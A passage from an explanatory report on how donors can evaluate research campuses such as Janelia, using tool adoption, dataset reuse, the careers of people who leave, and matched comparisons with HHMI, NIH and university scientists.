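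The sensor builds on a 1999 finding by Roger Tsien and colleagues that green fluorescent protein, which makes a jellyfish glow, still works after scientists rearrange it or insert another protein into it. Two Japanese groups independently used this finding to build calcium sensors in 2001, according to *Illuminating Brain Activities with Fluorescent Protein-Based Biosensors*. Junichi Nakai's group made GCaMP and the other made pericam.

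GCaMP was not clearly better than pericam. *Fluorescent Indicators For Biological Imaging of Monatomic Ions* reports that GCaMP's brightness rose by 3.5 times its resting level when it bound calcium, while that of one version of pericam rose by 7 times. However, GCaMP responded to lower concentrations of calcium. Later developers concentrated on GCaMP, but pericam might have done as well with the same attention.

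Seven years later, Mao, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Characterization and Subcellular Targeting of GCaMP-Type Genetically-Encoded Calcium Indicators*, tested GCaMP2 in mouse neurons and could still detect the response to a single electrical impulse only in some cells. The team, which included Nakai, worked at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Janelia and the Japanese institute RIKEN. GCaMP3, from Loren Looger's laboratory at Janelia, was four times as bright as GCaMP2 and brightened three times as much in response to calcium. Looger sent it to hundreds of scientists, and Janelia credits their feedback with prompting the work that led to GCaMP6.

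Janelia therefore can't claim a fixed percentage of GCaMP's use. A study that used GCaMP6 needed both the 2001 design and the later improvements, so Nakai's group and Janelia could each truthfully say that the study relied on their work. Splitting the credit in half, or by the number of authors or versions, would be arbitrary.

A donor can instead estimate how many studies needed Janelia's improvements. Suppose an evaluator reads a random 100 of the 6,000 studies and judges that 40 needed to detect signals too faint for an older sensor or a chemical dye, while the other 60 could have used one of these. Janelia could then say that its improvements were necessary for about 2,400 studies, with a range of 1,800 to 3,000 given the sample size. It would also have to say that all 6,000 relied on a design from Japan. The 2,400 figure would overstate Janelia's contribution if another group would soon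 have made an equally good sensor.

### Reuse of datasets

The Allen Institute in Seattle, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up and funded, has tracked the reuse of its data in unusual detail. Its Allen Brain Observatory recorded the activity of neurons in mice watching patterns, pictures and films. One dataset, first released in 2016, covers over 63,000 neurons filmed under a microscope. The other, from 2019, contains electrical recordings of over 40,000 units, most of them probably single neurons.

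De Vries, Siegle and colleagues (2023) report in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* that 104 papers and preprints, with first authors at 50 institutions, had reused these two datasets by the end of 2022. They sort the uses into three kinds.

The institute had to pass its electrodes through the hippocampus, a region important for memory, to reach areas that handle vision. It had not planned to study the hippocampus, but at least three papers used the recordings from it. One found hippocampal neurons that responded reliably to particular moments in a film, but not when the frames were out of order.

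One group compared six programs for working out which electrical signals come from the same neuron. In one recording, over 1,000 supposed neurons appeared in only one program's results, and only 73 appeared in the results of at least five. Simulations suggested that most of the neurons found by only one program were errors, so the comparison gave later users a way to remove such errors.

A third use was checking results against outside data. One laboratory had measured how precisely a mouse's neurons encode the angle of a pattern, and wanted to know whether its imaging method had affected the result. It found nearly the same variability in the Allen Institute's electrical recordings, and posted its preprint less than a month after those recordings came out.

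These examples all came from outside groups, but de Vries and colleagues don't separate inside from outside work in their total of 104. The total can be much larger than the number from outside groups. Staff at an archive of genetic data on Alzheimer's disease searched for papers that acknowledged its grants and read each one to confirm that it had used the data. They found 422 papers published between 2012 and April 2025, about half of them from outside the groups that had produced the data, according to *Genomic stewardship in Alzheimer's disease*. Only that half would count as reuse under the definition in this report.

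Most shared data has far fewer users. CRCNS, an archive that a single laboratory launched in 2008, held 150 datasets on the brain. De Vries and colleagues went through the 111 papers on the archive's publication list and found that researchers had reused 28 of the datasets (19 per cent) at least once, and four of those more than ten times each.

The true share is probably higher, because many users don't say where their data came from. One CRCNS dataset, from Karel Svoboda's laboratory at Janelia, contains recordings of calcium signals and electrical impulses from the same neurons. Researchers use it to test programs that infer the impulses from a sensor's glow. Google Scholar had tracked only five citations to the dataset, but de Vries and colleagues estimated that over 100 papers had probably used it. If so, that one dataset has nearly as many users as the archive had listed for all 150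 datasets. Many of the papers cited only the article about the sensor, named only the archive, or gave no source.

These figures do not show that the Allen Institute is much better at sharing, because its 104 is a number of papers and the 19 per cent is a share of datasets. The institute also designed its two surveys for other people to use and paid for software, documentation, tutorials and a summer workshop, while CRCNS mostly holds data that laboratories collected to answer their own questions. A donor who knew what each approach spent on collecting and sharing data could compare their costs per outside paper.

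Low rates of reuse are common in other fields too. *The PRIDE database at 20 years*, a 2025 update on an archive of protein data, reports that papers mention reanalysing fewer than 10 per cent of its datasets. Yet users downloaded an average of more than 100 terabytes a month between January 2022 and July 2024. The archive counts a dataset as reanalysed when a paper gives its reference number, so the count also misses users who don't give one.

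Newer figures for brain data mostly cover size and downloads. DANDI, an archive that requires a standard format, held over 400 datasets in July 2025 and has since passed 800. Its users had downloaded more than 8 petabytes by 2025, according to *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia*. That is about nine times the size of the archive, but a few popular datasets could account for most of the downloads. The Allen Institute now invites users to report on *Open Science Stories* what they have done with its resources. This will turn up good examples, but users whose downloads led to nothing are unlikely to respond.

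AI may soon make download counts for data as hard to interpret as those for software. *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive* (Magland, Ly and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant that helps researchers find and explore datasets, and a system that writes an introductory analysis of each one. Specialists found most of the system's 12 trial analyses very helpful. Such tools could increase real reuse, since unfamiliar formats put many people off, but they could also open hundreds of datasets that no scientist goes on to study.

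### Free and well-promoted tools

A tool can spread because it is free and easy to get, even if it is no better than its rivals. This is a serious objection to judging a campus by how widely its tools are adopted, because a campus can afford to distribute them and most universities can't. Litvina, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *BRAIN Initiative*, explain that university scientists seldom have the training or money to turn a prototype into something others can use, and that their careers don't reward them for it. Other laboratories could therefore adopt a sensor from Janelia more widely than a better one from a university.

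There is strong evidence that access alone matters. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied cell lines and other biological materials that moved from small collections into a major repository for reasons unrelated to how much scientists used them. Citations to the articles describing these materials rose by 57 to 135 per cent after the move, depending on the method of calculation, although the materials themselves had not changed. The study compared 108 such articles with 108 similar ones whose materials had not moved, according to MIT News' *How research goes viral*.

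Simpler comparisons overstate the effect of access. In *Addgene depositors get more citations*, Zyontz and Thompson found that papers whose authors had deposited plasmids with Addgene received two to three times as many citations as other papers in the same journals. But scientists may be more likely to deposit materials they expect others to want, and Zyontz and Thompson accept that the deposits probably don't explain the whole difference. Furman and Stern largely avoided this problem by following the same articles before and after a move their authors had not chosen.

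Even their result doesn't show that distribution is mere promotion, because the repository also tests materials to confirm what they are, and laboratories have wasted years on contaminated cells. The rise was 116 per cent for articles in lesser-known journals and 70 per cent for those in leading ones, perhaps because readers had more doubts about the lesser-known work. A laboratory that receives a reliable reagent within a week is better off than one that has to beg a rival for a sample. A donor who wants to speed up science should count that as a benefit, but can't treat wide adoption as proof of a better design.

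Judging whether one tool is better than another takes a direct comparison, preferably by people who made neither. Yamada and Mikoshiba (2012), who worked in Japan, made one for Janelia's calcium sensor, GCaMP3, in *Quantitative comparison of novel GCaMP-type genetically encoded Ca2+ indicators in mammalian neurons*. Another group had modified GCaMP3 to make a family of sensors called GECOs, which had done better in earlier tests outside neurons. Yamada and Mikoshiba put the sensors into neurons in slices of mouse brain and measured how each responded to electrical impulses. None of the GECOs did better than GCaMP3. Laboratories that stayed with GCaMP3 therefore had a good reason to, at least for this kind of experiment, though the test doesn't show whether they knew that when they chose it.

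Order records can help show which tool laboratories choose when they have alternatives. If a repository offers two rival sensors at the same price, neither has an advantage in cost or delivery, so an evaluator can find laboratories that ordered both and see which one they published with. Laboratories would still tend to favour the better-known sensor, so it would be worth asking some of them whether they had tested the two side by side. A donor could also pay a few outside laboratories to run a test like Yamada and Mikoshiba's whenever a campus releases a major tool, without telling them which sample came from the campus.

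## The later careers of people who leave

Order records show when a sensor reaches a new laboratory, but they don't capture the know-how that its makers take with them when they change jobs, such as how to keep a home-built microscope aligned or when to give up on a failing experiment. Zyontz's CRISPR study suggests that being near such people helps others to use a method. Careers are therefore evidence of influence that doesn't show up in papers and shipments. Janelia should provide plenty of this evidence, because nearly everyone eventually leaves, and Rubin and O'Shea hope that they will "transform their future host institutions".

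Gwyneth Card, who studies how flies choose an escape manoeuvre, left Janelia for Columbia University in August 2022 after 12 years. According to Janelia (2022), Card planned to set up a shared centre for fly technology there, starting with a robot to help maintain 10,000 fly lines from Janelia. If other Columbia laboratories now use those flies, part of Janelia's influence came through Card's move.

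New recruits also bring methods to a campus. Philipp Keller came to Janelia from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, where Ernst Stelzer's laboratory had developed light sheet microscopy. Keller brought the technique with him and hired two colleagues from the same institution to improve it. In 2013 his team and a Janelia colleague used it to image activity throughout a zebrafish's brain, according to a Janelia profile of early-career group leaders. If one of Keller's former postdocs builds a similar microscope elsewhere, Stelzer's laboratory deserves some of the credit.

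### Career indicators

| Indicator | How to count it | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| First job | Position one year after leaving | Recruiting and the campus's name |
| Independence | Share running their own group five or ten years after leaving | Recruiting and the campus together |
| Prizes | Awards, with the date of the work they honour | Recruiting, if the work came first |
| Companies founded | Companies still operating after five years | The field and local investors, as well as the campus |
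| Use of methods | Share still using or teaching a campus method | The campus |

A campus that hires people who would have succeeded anyway will do well on most of these measures. As a graduate student, Card had already been the first to describe the precise actions a fly uses to escape. Rubin and O'Shea report that many recruits gave up tenure to join Janelia, so a later professorship would only return them to the kind of position they had before. Tzumin Lee, who left in the same month as Card for a chair at the University of Michigan, had held faculty posts at two universities before Janelia. An evaluator should record each person's position on arrival and count only the change from it.

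Prizes need the same care, because a campus can hire people who have already won them. An undated flyer from Janelia lists one Nobel Prize winner, Eric Betzig, and eight members of the National Academy of Sciences among its group leaders, but gives no dates for the work that earned these honours.

Leavers' continued use of a campus's methods is the best measure of the campus itself, if those methods aren't already common. Suppose 30 of 40 neuroscientists who left a campus still use its calcium sensor. If 28 of 40 similar neuroscientists elsewhere use it too, we can infer very little from this about what the campus taught the leavers. It would be better to test a method that few outsiders use, or to look for evidence that leavers' own students have learned the method.

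The first job after leaving is the quickest to record, but it may be another temporary post. Flatiron research fellows stay for two years, or three if renewed, according to *Flatiron Research Fellow, Center for Computational Mathematics*, the institute's advertisement for posts starting in 2027. A fellow who joined when the institute opened in 2016 and stayed for three years won't reach ten years after leaving until 2029.

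### Published outcomes

About 40 per cent of former Janelia postdocs have become faculty members or group leaders, compared with a national average of about 10 per cent, according to Janelia's page for prospective postdocs. The flyer gives the figure as 41 per cent. Neither gives a date or the number of people, and the page cites no source for the national average.

Figures from a single university suggest that the comparison is too generous. *Tracking Career Outcomes for Postdoctoral Scholars* (Silva, Des Jarlais and colleagues, 2016) studied people who had left the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a leading centre for biomedical research. Among those with a PhD but no medical degree, 37 per cent of those working in the United States (336 of 899) and 54 per cent of those working abroad (179 of 329) held faculty or equivalent posts. The combined share was 42 per cent, about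 the same as at Janelia.

| Group | Period | People traced | In faculty or group leader posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janelia postdocs | Not given | Not given | About 40% |
| UCSF postdocs | Left 2000–2013 | 1,228 | 42% |
| Berkeley Lab postdocs | Employed 2015 to April 2020 | Over 1,000 | About 18% |
| Janelia group leaders | – | – | No published rate found |
| Flatiron fellows | – | – | No published rate found |

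The Berkeley figure comes from Berkeley Lab (2021). At this US government laboratory in California, 34.2 per cent of former postdocs had gone to academic institutions, and 53 per cent of those held faculty positions. The figure leaves out people who lead groups in government laboratories, whom Silva and colleagues would have counted. The two groups also work in different fields and had different amounts of time to find a post, so the table can't be used to rank the three institutions. The table does suggest that other selective biomedical institutions share most of Janelia's lead over the national average.

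Janelia's figure may include people Janelia promoted. Janelia's *Alumni* page for Betzig's laboratory lists Na Ji as an associate professor at Berkeley, but Ji ran a laboratory at Janelia between leaving Betzig's and moving to Berkeley. Of the 417 former UCSF postdocs with faculty posts in the United States, 92 held them at UCSF. Keeping a good postdoc may be sensible, but it doesn't show a donor what other institutions think of the campus's training.

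Janelia's *Former Labs* lists 43 group leaders' laboratories. It gives dates for 41 of them but not where the leaders went next. Half of the 41 closed within about seven years, and only eight lasted ten years or more. The list omits Card and Albert Lee. Lee went to Harvard Medical School and its affiliated hospital in 2023.

Flatiron's records give more detail about individuals. The Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute Alumni Network* lists names, years and later employers, but no totals or rates. One of its 12 pages has seven entries. Three are research fellows, who went to Amazon, Peking University and the University of California, Santa Cruz. The other four are research analysts, one of them an undergraduate. Anyone calculating a rate would have to separate the two groups first, because an undergraduate is unlikely to become a professor within two years.

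### Transfer awards

Janelia group leaders who have completed a ten-year term can apply to become HHMI investigators and take that support to a university. Rubin and O'Shea call this a "transfer ticket". Those who fail the ten-year review get two years of transitional funding, worth roughly $1.5 million in total. A new HHMI investigator receives about $11 million over seven years, including salary, and can renew, according to the Vallee Foundation, which supports biomedical scientists. Investigator funding is therefore about twice as much per year as transitional funding and lasts at least three and a half times as long.

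Card, Tzumin Lee and Albert Lee all left with investigator posts. These awards come from HHMI, Janelia's owner, though the title "HHMI investigator" sounds like an outside honour. They make Janelia's record look stronger than it is. A university takes less risk in hiring a professor whose salary and research HHMI will pay for, so the job offer is weaker evidence of the scientist's quality than an ordinary one. HHMI's continuing support will also contribute to the scientist's papers and prizes over the next decade, but a career table would probably credit them to the years at Janelia.

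HHMI decides who qualifies for the awards through what its *Investigator Phase out and Gift Options* calls a transition review. Rubin and O'Shea argue that this lets HHMI judge a scientist separately from deciding whether Janelia should stay in the scientist's field. This seems a good reason to have the awards, but because HHMI chooses the recipients, the awards aren't independent evidence that Janelia works.

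A fairer record would separate leavers with investigator posts, those with transitional funding and those with neither. An evaluator could then compare the first group with investigators HHMI appointed from universities in the same years, since both have similar funding. The useful time to assess the second group is a few years after the transitional funding runs out, when a scientist must have found other support or closed the laboratory.

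The 2026 closures will complicate the record further. The extra transition money should help the departing rodent laboratories relocate, but one group leader told McMurray they worried about competing for ordinary jobs without outside early-career grants or many papers. So a poor first job after leaving could reflect the campus's rules more than the scientist's ability.

### Forty leavers

Suppose 40 people leave a campus and 20 of them have faculty posts five years later, a rate of 50 per cent. In a matched group of scientists who resembled them before they joined, the rate is 45 per cent. The campus appears to have raised its former members' chances of holding a faculty post by five percentage points.

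The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the rate and n is the number of people. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) = 0.079, or about eight points, which is larger than the gap. A 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors each way, from 35 to 65 per cent, so the campus could have lowered its people's chances by 10 points or raised them by 20.

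Even this assumes that the 45 per cent is exact. If the matched group also has 40 people, 18 of them have faculty posts, so the groups differ by only two people and the standard error of the gap is about 11 points.

With a very large matched group, 25 of the 40 leavers would need faculty posts before chance became an unlikely explanation. Detecting a true gap of five percentage points would require about 400 leavers. In 2006, Rubin expected to hire about four group leaders a year, according to The Scientist's *Janelia Farm staffing up*. If they left at the same rate, it would take 100 years to reach 400 departures.

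Postdocs provide a larger sample. Janelia had about 95 in its laboratories in 2019, and they can stay for at most five years, so at least 19 should leave each year, and it would take about two decades for 400 to leave. But the groups become small again when postdocs are divided by laboratory. Silva and colleagues studied UCSF mentors with at least ten former postdocs and found that the share with faculty posts ranged from 9 to 93 per cent across mentors, but they declined to draw conclusions about the mentors from such small groups. If one of a mentor's 11 former postdocs has a faculty post, the share is 9 per cent, and one more appointment would double it.

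For the 40 group leaders, a donor would do better to review what each has done since leaving. This can't establish an average effect, but it can show which methods they took with them and who has since learned those methods.

### Leavers who are hard to find

Suppose 50 people actually left the campus in the example, but it could trace only 40. If none of the other ten has a faculty post, the true rate is 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent, which is below the matched group's 45 per cent. If all ten do, the rate is 60 per cent. The missing people are probably less likely than the rest to have faculty posts, because university websites make professors easy to find.

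The remedy is full cohort tracking, which means listing everyone who left in a given period before looking up what any of them did. Silva and colleagues started from reports that the NIH requires for its training grants, which cover people for ten years after they leave. They checked each person's current job, using published papers and university websites for academics and mainly LinkedIn for everyone else. They could not account for ten of the 899 PhDs working in the United States. But their starting list covered only about a third of the postdocs who left UCSF in those years.

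Berkeley Lab found current information for 95 per cent of its former postdocs, of whom 18 per cent had faculty posts. The share among all former postdocs would be about 22 per cent if every missing person were a professor and about 17 per cent if none were. That uncertainty is small enough for a donor to accept. Janelia and Flatiron have payroll records, so either could draw up a complete list of former staff without relying on alumni to volunteer.

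### Prestige and rejected applicants

A well-known campus can help people get jobs without teaching them anything. Silva and colleagues cite a study of university hiring by Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore (2015), in which people from an elite quarter of institutions filled 70 to 85 per cent of career-track positions. Those institutions may train people better, attract better people, or have names that impress hiring committees, and the hiring figures can't separate these explanations.

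An evaluator can address the second problem by taking the selection committee's ranking of finalists and comparing, years later, the last few people hired with the first few turned down. If the ranking near the cut-off was close to random, the two groups should have had similar prospects. Including applicants rejected early would bias the comparison, because many of them probably had weaker records. A campus with four hires a year and one runner-up for each would need ten years to assemble 40 pairs, and the comparison would then be subject to the sampling error described above.

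This comparison still can't separate the effect of the campus's name from the effect of its training, because the people it hired got both and the rejected applicants got neither. Looking separately at rejected applicants who went to equally famous institutions would reduce the problem, as would giving more weight to independence after ten years than to the first job. Azoulay and colleagues found that status matters most when readers are unsure how good a paper is. The same is probably true of hiring committees, which know much less about a new postdoc than about someone who has run a laboratory for a decade.

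### Staff scientists and industry jobs

The success rate of UCSF postdocs depends on which jobs count as success. Of those working in the United States, 37 per cent had faculty posts, 81 per cent were in research or teaching jobs, and 93 per cent were in research, teaching or other science-related work. Counting only tenure-track posts would give a lower rate than counting all faculty posts. Of the 92 people with faculty posts at UCSF, only 19 were in the university's tenure-track series.

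Counting only the people who become faculty is particularly unsuitable for a campus that builds tools. In 2019, three-quarters of Janelia's research employees with six-figure salaries were not group leaders. They included the staff scientists who provide continuity in its laboratories and project teams. A postdoc who becomes a staff scientist and keeps a microscope running for thirty laboratories may do more for science than one who becomes a professor and stops building microscopes.

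Companies can spread methods too. Liang Gao went from Betzig's laboratory to Intelligent Imaging Innovations, which makes microscopes, and someone in such a job could bring a technique to more laboratories than a professor could by training people. Silva and colleagues classified jobs by both sector and type of work, which separated researchers at companies from people who had left science. A campus could also record whether each person still uses or teaches its methods. A professor who had dropped them would then count as a faculty appointment but not as evidence that the methods had spread.

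## Comparing a campus with university laboratories

Even a complete count of what a campus's scientists have made, shipped and gone on to do does not show how much the campus has added, because university laboratories might have done the same work without it. Rubin and O'Shea applied a "deletion test" to Janelia, considering whether anyone else would have done the work in the same time.

The test is pass-or-fail, so a tool that came two years before its nearest rival can get the same result as one that came twenty years before. A donor learns more by asking how much sooner the work appeared and how much better it was than the alternative would have been.

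### Years of acceleration

Suppose a campus releases a tool that 100 laboratories use each year for ten years. A simple count gives 1,000 laboratory-years of use. If another group would have released an equally good tool three years later, the campus deserves credit only for the first three years, which is 3 × 100 = 300 laboratory-years. If the other group's tool would have been only 80 per cent as good, the campus also deserves credit for a fifth of its tool's value in each of the remaining seven years. That adds 7 × 100 × 0.2 = 140, for a total of 440.

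These figures assume that every laboratory would have taken up the rival as soon as it appeared, but use usually grows slowly. Suppose instead that 10 laboratories use the tool in its first year and 20 more join each year, so that 190 use it in the tenth year and the total is again 1,000 laboratory-years. An equal rival that came three years later might have been used by just as many laboratories from then on. The credit is then only the use in the first three years, 10 + 30 + 50 = 90 laboratory-years. But if the rival had started from 10 laboratories and grown at the same pace, it would have had only 490 laboratory-years by the end of the decade, and the credit for the same three-year lead is 1,000 − 490 = 510, more than five times as much.

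The hardest number to find is the date when a rival would have produced a similar tool. It is sometimes known. Pericam, for example, came out in the same year as the first GCaMP, so the field would have had a calcium sensor of this kind anyway. Most tools have no such published rival, because a group that loses a race often drops its project and leaves no record of how close it came. When a campus releases a tool, it could ask rival developers how much longer they would have needed. Their answers would be guesses, and probably optimistic ones. Still, if they ranged from one year to four, the credit in the first example would be between 100 and 400 laboratory-years, which would rule out the figure of 1,000.

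If a campus had never existed, most of its scientists would have worked somewhere else, and some would have tried to build the same tools there with less help. The donor would also have spent the money on something else, such as the sixty extra investigators that HHMI considered funding instead of Janelia.

### A matched comparison of HHMI investigators

A matched comparison follows scientists at an institute alongside others who resembled them before they joined. No published study does this for Janelia's group leaders, but a well-known one does so for HHMI investigators. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 life scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes.

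The prizes were small, so the winners still depended on other grants, mainly from the NIH. Those grants paid for specified projects, and the NIH was quick to stop funding a scientist whose project had failed. HHMI gave most of its investigators five years, let them change direction whenever they liked, and paid for two more years if it decided not to renew. Its first review was lenient. An investigator's recent papers did not clearly affect the chance of a first renewal, though they did affect the chance of a second.

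The investigators were more accomplished than the prize winners at the start, with an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1 per cent by citations before their appointment, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this difference in two steps.

They first estimated each scientist's probability of becoming an investigator (the propensity score) from facts such as the number of highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex and type of laboratory. They left out 4 investigators and 45 prize winners who had no reasonable counterpart in the other group. They then weighted each remaining prize winner in proportion to p ÷ (1 − p), where p is this probability. A prize winner with a 50 per cent chance has a weight of 1, and one with a 10 per cent chance has a weight of 0.11, so the comparison gives the most weight to the prize winners who were most similar to investigators.

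The second step was a difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed instead of where each ended up. With invented numbers for papers per year, it works like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Weighted prize winners | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Gap | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The estimated effect of HHMI appointment is one paper a year, because the investigators published two more papers a year than the comparison group after appointment but were already publishing one more before it. Subtracting the earlier gap removes any fixed advantage in talent or energy. It doesn't remove differences in how fast the groups' output was already growing, so the method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without HHMI.

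By this method, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, of top 5 per cent papers by 55 per cent, and of top 1 per cent papers by 96 per cent. The investigators' output stayed level with that of the weighted prize winners for about three years and pulled ahead only after four or five. A donor who made this comparison at a five-year review would therefore have found very little gain.

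Azoulay and colleagues also counted flops, which they defined as papers that did worse, for their year, than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. The investigators had 35 per cent more flops than the prize winners. The researchers take this as a sign that the money encouraged risk, since an institute that only picked brilliant people would not expect more failures. This is the weakest of the results, though, because the gap appears only after statistical adjustment. The raw averages were almost the same, at 3.5 flops per investigator and 3.4 per prize winner.

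All of these investigators worked at universities, where they typically led groups of 10 to 25 people and could still apply for NIH grants. The study therefore tests a style of funding, not whether scientists do better on a campus where they work in small groups, with engineers nearby and no students to teach. If its findings are right, they set a higher standard for Janelia, because they suggest that the investigators HHMI could have funded instead would have done very well.

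### How much was selection?

José Luis Ricón, on his website Nintil, argues that the evidence is too weak to support the 96 per cent. HHMI's judges studied each shortlisted scientist's work and plans in depth, while the statistical model used only counts and categories. Ricón compares the problem to picking fund managers. Among the hundred funds with the best results over five years, some have skilful managers and others have lucky ones, and nobody can tell which from the results alone. The lucky managers' results then fall back. If HHMI's judges could recognise skilful scientists whom the model's data could not distinguish from lucky ones, a gap would open after the appointment even if HHMI's money had no effect.

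Ricón adds that the model explained only 16 per cent of the variation in who was appointed. This overstates the problem, because the figure is a pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is usually much lower than a true share of variation. But the main point still holds, because no model built from such data could account for what the judges knew.

Azoulay and colleagues also ran the difference-in-differences without the weights, and Ricón notes that the gain in top papers then falls to 43 per cent. He describes the weighted method as more exposed to trends that began before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues consider the unweighted method more exposed, because investigators had been doing unusually well just before HHMI chose them. That method therefore measures their progress from a temporary high, which could make the gain look too small.

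The weighted and unweighted estimates are both imprecise, so the choice between them matters less than it seems. Based on the published standard errors, the 95 per cent range is roughly 23 to 215 per cent for the weighted estimate and 8 to 92 per cent for the unweighted one.

Azoulay and colleagues anticipated the objection about selection and accept that they can't rule it out. They reply that the prize juries and HHMI's panels drew on similar senior scientists, so HHMI's judges were unlikely to be better at spotting talent. But the juries chose people at the very start of their careers, while HHMI chose several years later, when candidates had much longer records to judge. They also reply that universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not put themselves forward. Ricón answers that universities knew what HHMI liked. The best reply is probably that the prize winners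 and the HHMI investigators had been working on equally new topics before the appointment, and that the investigators then moved further from their old subjects.

HHMI's support probably helped, though the gain could be a fifth or a doubling. Money may explain part of it, since Azoulay and colleagues point out that the investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The status effect on citations, though small, also adds to the measured gain.

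### Expert ratings and the Pioneer Award

NIH began its Director's Pioneer Award in 2004 as an experiment, after scientists complained that its standard project grant, the R01, discouraged risk by requiring detailed plans and preliminary results. The award funds a scientist for up to five years based on past work and a short description of planned work. *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) assessed the winners from 2004 to 2006 for impact and innovation, using citations and expert review.

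The evaluation, whose results Nintil summarises in detail, compared 35 Pioneers with HHMI investigators, finalists who had missed the award, similar scientists on R01 grants, and randomly chosen R01 grants. In addition, 94 experts rated 1,923 papers, mostly those the scientists considered their best. The experts rated the HHMI investigators slightly above the Pioneers, and both well above the R01 scientists. A Pioneer in the bottom quarter of the ratings scored about as well as a matched R01 scientist in the top quarter.

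Expert ratings can pick up qualities that citation counts miss. The experts noticed, for example, that HHMI investigators more often used difficult or unproven techniques and did less work of direct medical use. But their scores for impact and innovation were almost interchangeable, which suggests that they had formed one overall opinion of each paper and reported it twice. Recognising an author's name may also influence a reviewer's ratings.

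The results per dollar are quite different. A Pioneer Award costs about twice as much as an average R01 grant, so the evaluation drew 30 random sets of R01 grants, each with the same total cost as the Pioneer awards. The Pioneers published fewer than 300 papers, and the random sets produced about twice as many. Most of the random sets also had more citations in total.

The average cost of a paper doesn't settle whether the award was worth its price, because NIH wanted a few exceptional papers, and Ricón found no figure for the cost of those. A donor to a campus also has to choose which output to divide the cost by. If the donor wants one new microscope that changes a field, the average cost of a paper is irrelevant.

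The finalists were the most promising comparison group because they had nearly won, but their records before the award were slightly weaker than the winners'. Afterwards, they looked more like the matched R01 scientists. The award may have helped the winners, or the judges may have chosen well.

An earlier report on the award, which Nintil also describes, comes closer to a real deletion test because it covers what unsuccessful applicants did with their ideas. About 80 per cent said they had pursued them at least in part, using other grants or no grant at all, and 24 per cent said they had done so completely. If the same were true of a campus, deleting it would stop only about a fifth of its projects outright. Large tools may be an exception, because one scientist can follow up an idea with money left over from another grant but can't run a team of thirty protein engineers that way.

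### In-house research at NIH

NIH also runs its own laboratories, which resemble a donor's campus more than the HHMI investigators do. Their senior scientists don't have to apply for grants, and outside boards review their work about every four years. As of 2020, the economists Pierre Azoulay and Danielle Li knew of no evidence on whether such in-house research did better or worse than grant-funded research, according to a passage that Nintil quotes.

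In *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues have since compared 1,594 in-house projects with 97,054 grants to universities and other outside institutions, all from 2009 to 2019. They divided each project's cost by its output, measured in several ways, and adjusted for the topic and the scientist's record. As a further check, they matched each in-house project with the most similar outside grants.

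Outside grants produced papers and citations at lower cost, but in-house projects cost less per citation from clinical research, such as trials of new treatments, which is closer to NIH's purpose. The longer in-house projects studied people less than the longer outside ones did, so studying people more often does not seem to explain the in-house advantage. Zheng and colleagues suggest that NIH hires scientists whose interests match its own, though they did not test this.

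Some of the universities' advantage arises because they pay part of the cost of research, including some of the cost of students, from their own funds rather than NIH's. Zheng and colleagues allowed for this by raising the overheads on outside grants by 30 per cent, and the advantage in papers shrank but did not disappear. A donor concerned only with its own budget can treat the universities' contribution as a bargain, but one that wants to know whether a campus is a good use of society's resources has to count it.

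Costs per grant can also be misleading because university laboratories often hold several grants at once and acknowledge all of them in the same paper. If every grant gets full credit for that paper, the work each one funded looks cheaper than it was.

For Janelia, the equivalent of clinical citations would be the use of its tools in other laboratories. Zheng and colleagues' result suggests that a campus could spend more per paper than universities do and still spend less to achieve what it was set up to do. Nobody has made that comparison, partly because universities keep poor records of the tools they send out.

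### Scientists who change institutions

Economists study scientists who move to separate the effect of a scientist's surroundings from that of the scientist. Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Where Discovery Happens*, identified 37,809 life scientists who had moved between US institutions and based their main estimates on the about 17,000 who moved only once. They gave each scientist a yearly score based on papers in fifteen journals, with more credit for papers that were highly cited or in prominent journals.

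For each move, Chandra and Xu calculated the gap in average output between the old institution and the new one, excluding the mover, and then measured how much of that gap the mover closed. Suppose scientists at the new institution produce 20 per cent more than those at the old one. If the mover's output rises by 10 per cent, surroundings explain half the gap. Chandra and Xu found that surroundings explained 50 to 60 per cent of the gap between institutions. In the ten years before a move, scientists' output showed no sign of moving towards the average at their next institution, which is some evidence that institutions were not just recruiting people whose output was already rising.

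About two-thirds of this effect came from the presence of stars, the top 5 per cent of scientists at each institution. That figure deserves less trust than the overall one, because a draft from the year before, *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery* (Chandra and Xu, 2024), put the share due to stars at 20 to 25 per cent and the effect of the institution at 40 to 50 per cent.

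In the July 2025 paper, scientists who moved up gained more than those who moved down lost. In the revised abstract of *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, Chandra and Xu (2025) describe the gains and losses as symmetrical and infer that scientists do not keep an institution's advantages when they leave. If that is right, a campus could greatly help its scientists while they are there without affecting their later papers, and career records would understate what it had done.

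Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used staff lists from US research universities to find 11,535 professors in all fields who had moved between 2011 and 2020. They matched each of 6,837 movers with three professors who had stayed and who had the same department, rank and approximate year of PhD, and a similar number of recent papers, for a total of 27,348 people. They then compared each person's three years before the move with the three years after it.

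The movers' output changed by almost exactly as much as the others'. The estimated effect of a move on the logarithm of papers was −0.006, or less than 1 per cent, and the effects on citations were also close to zero. The clearest change was a rise of about two percentage points in the share of their co-authors who were new. Yan and Ni conclude that famous universities mostly attract professors who are already productive.

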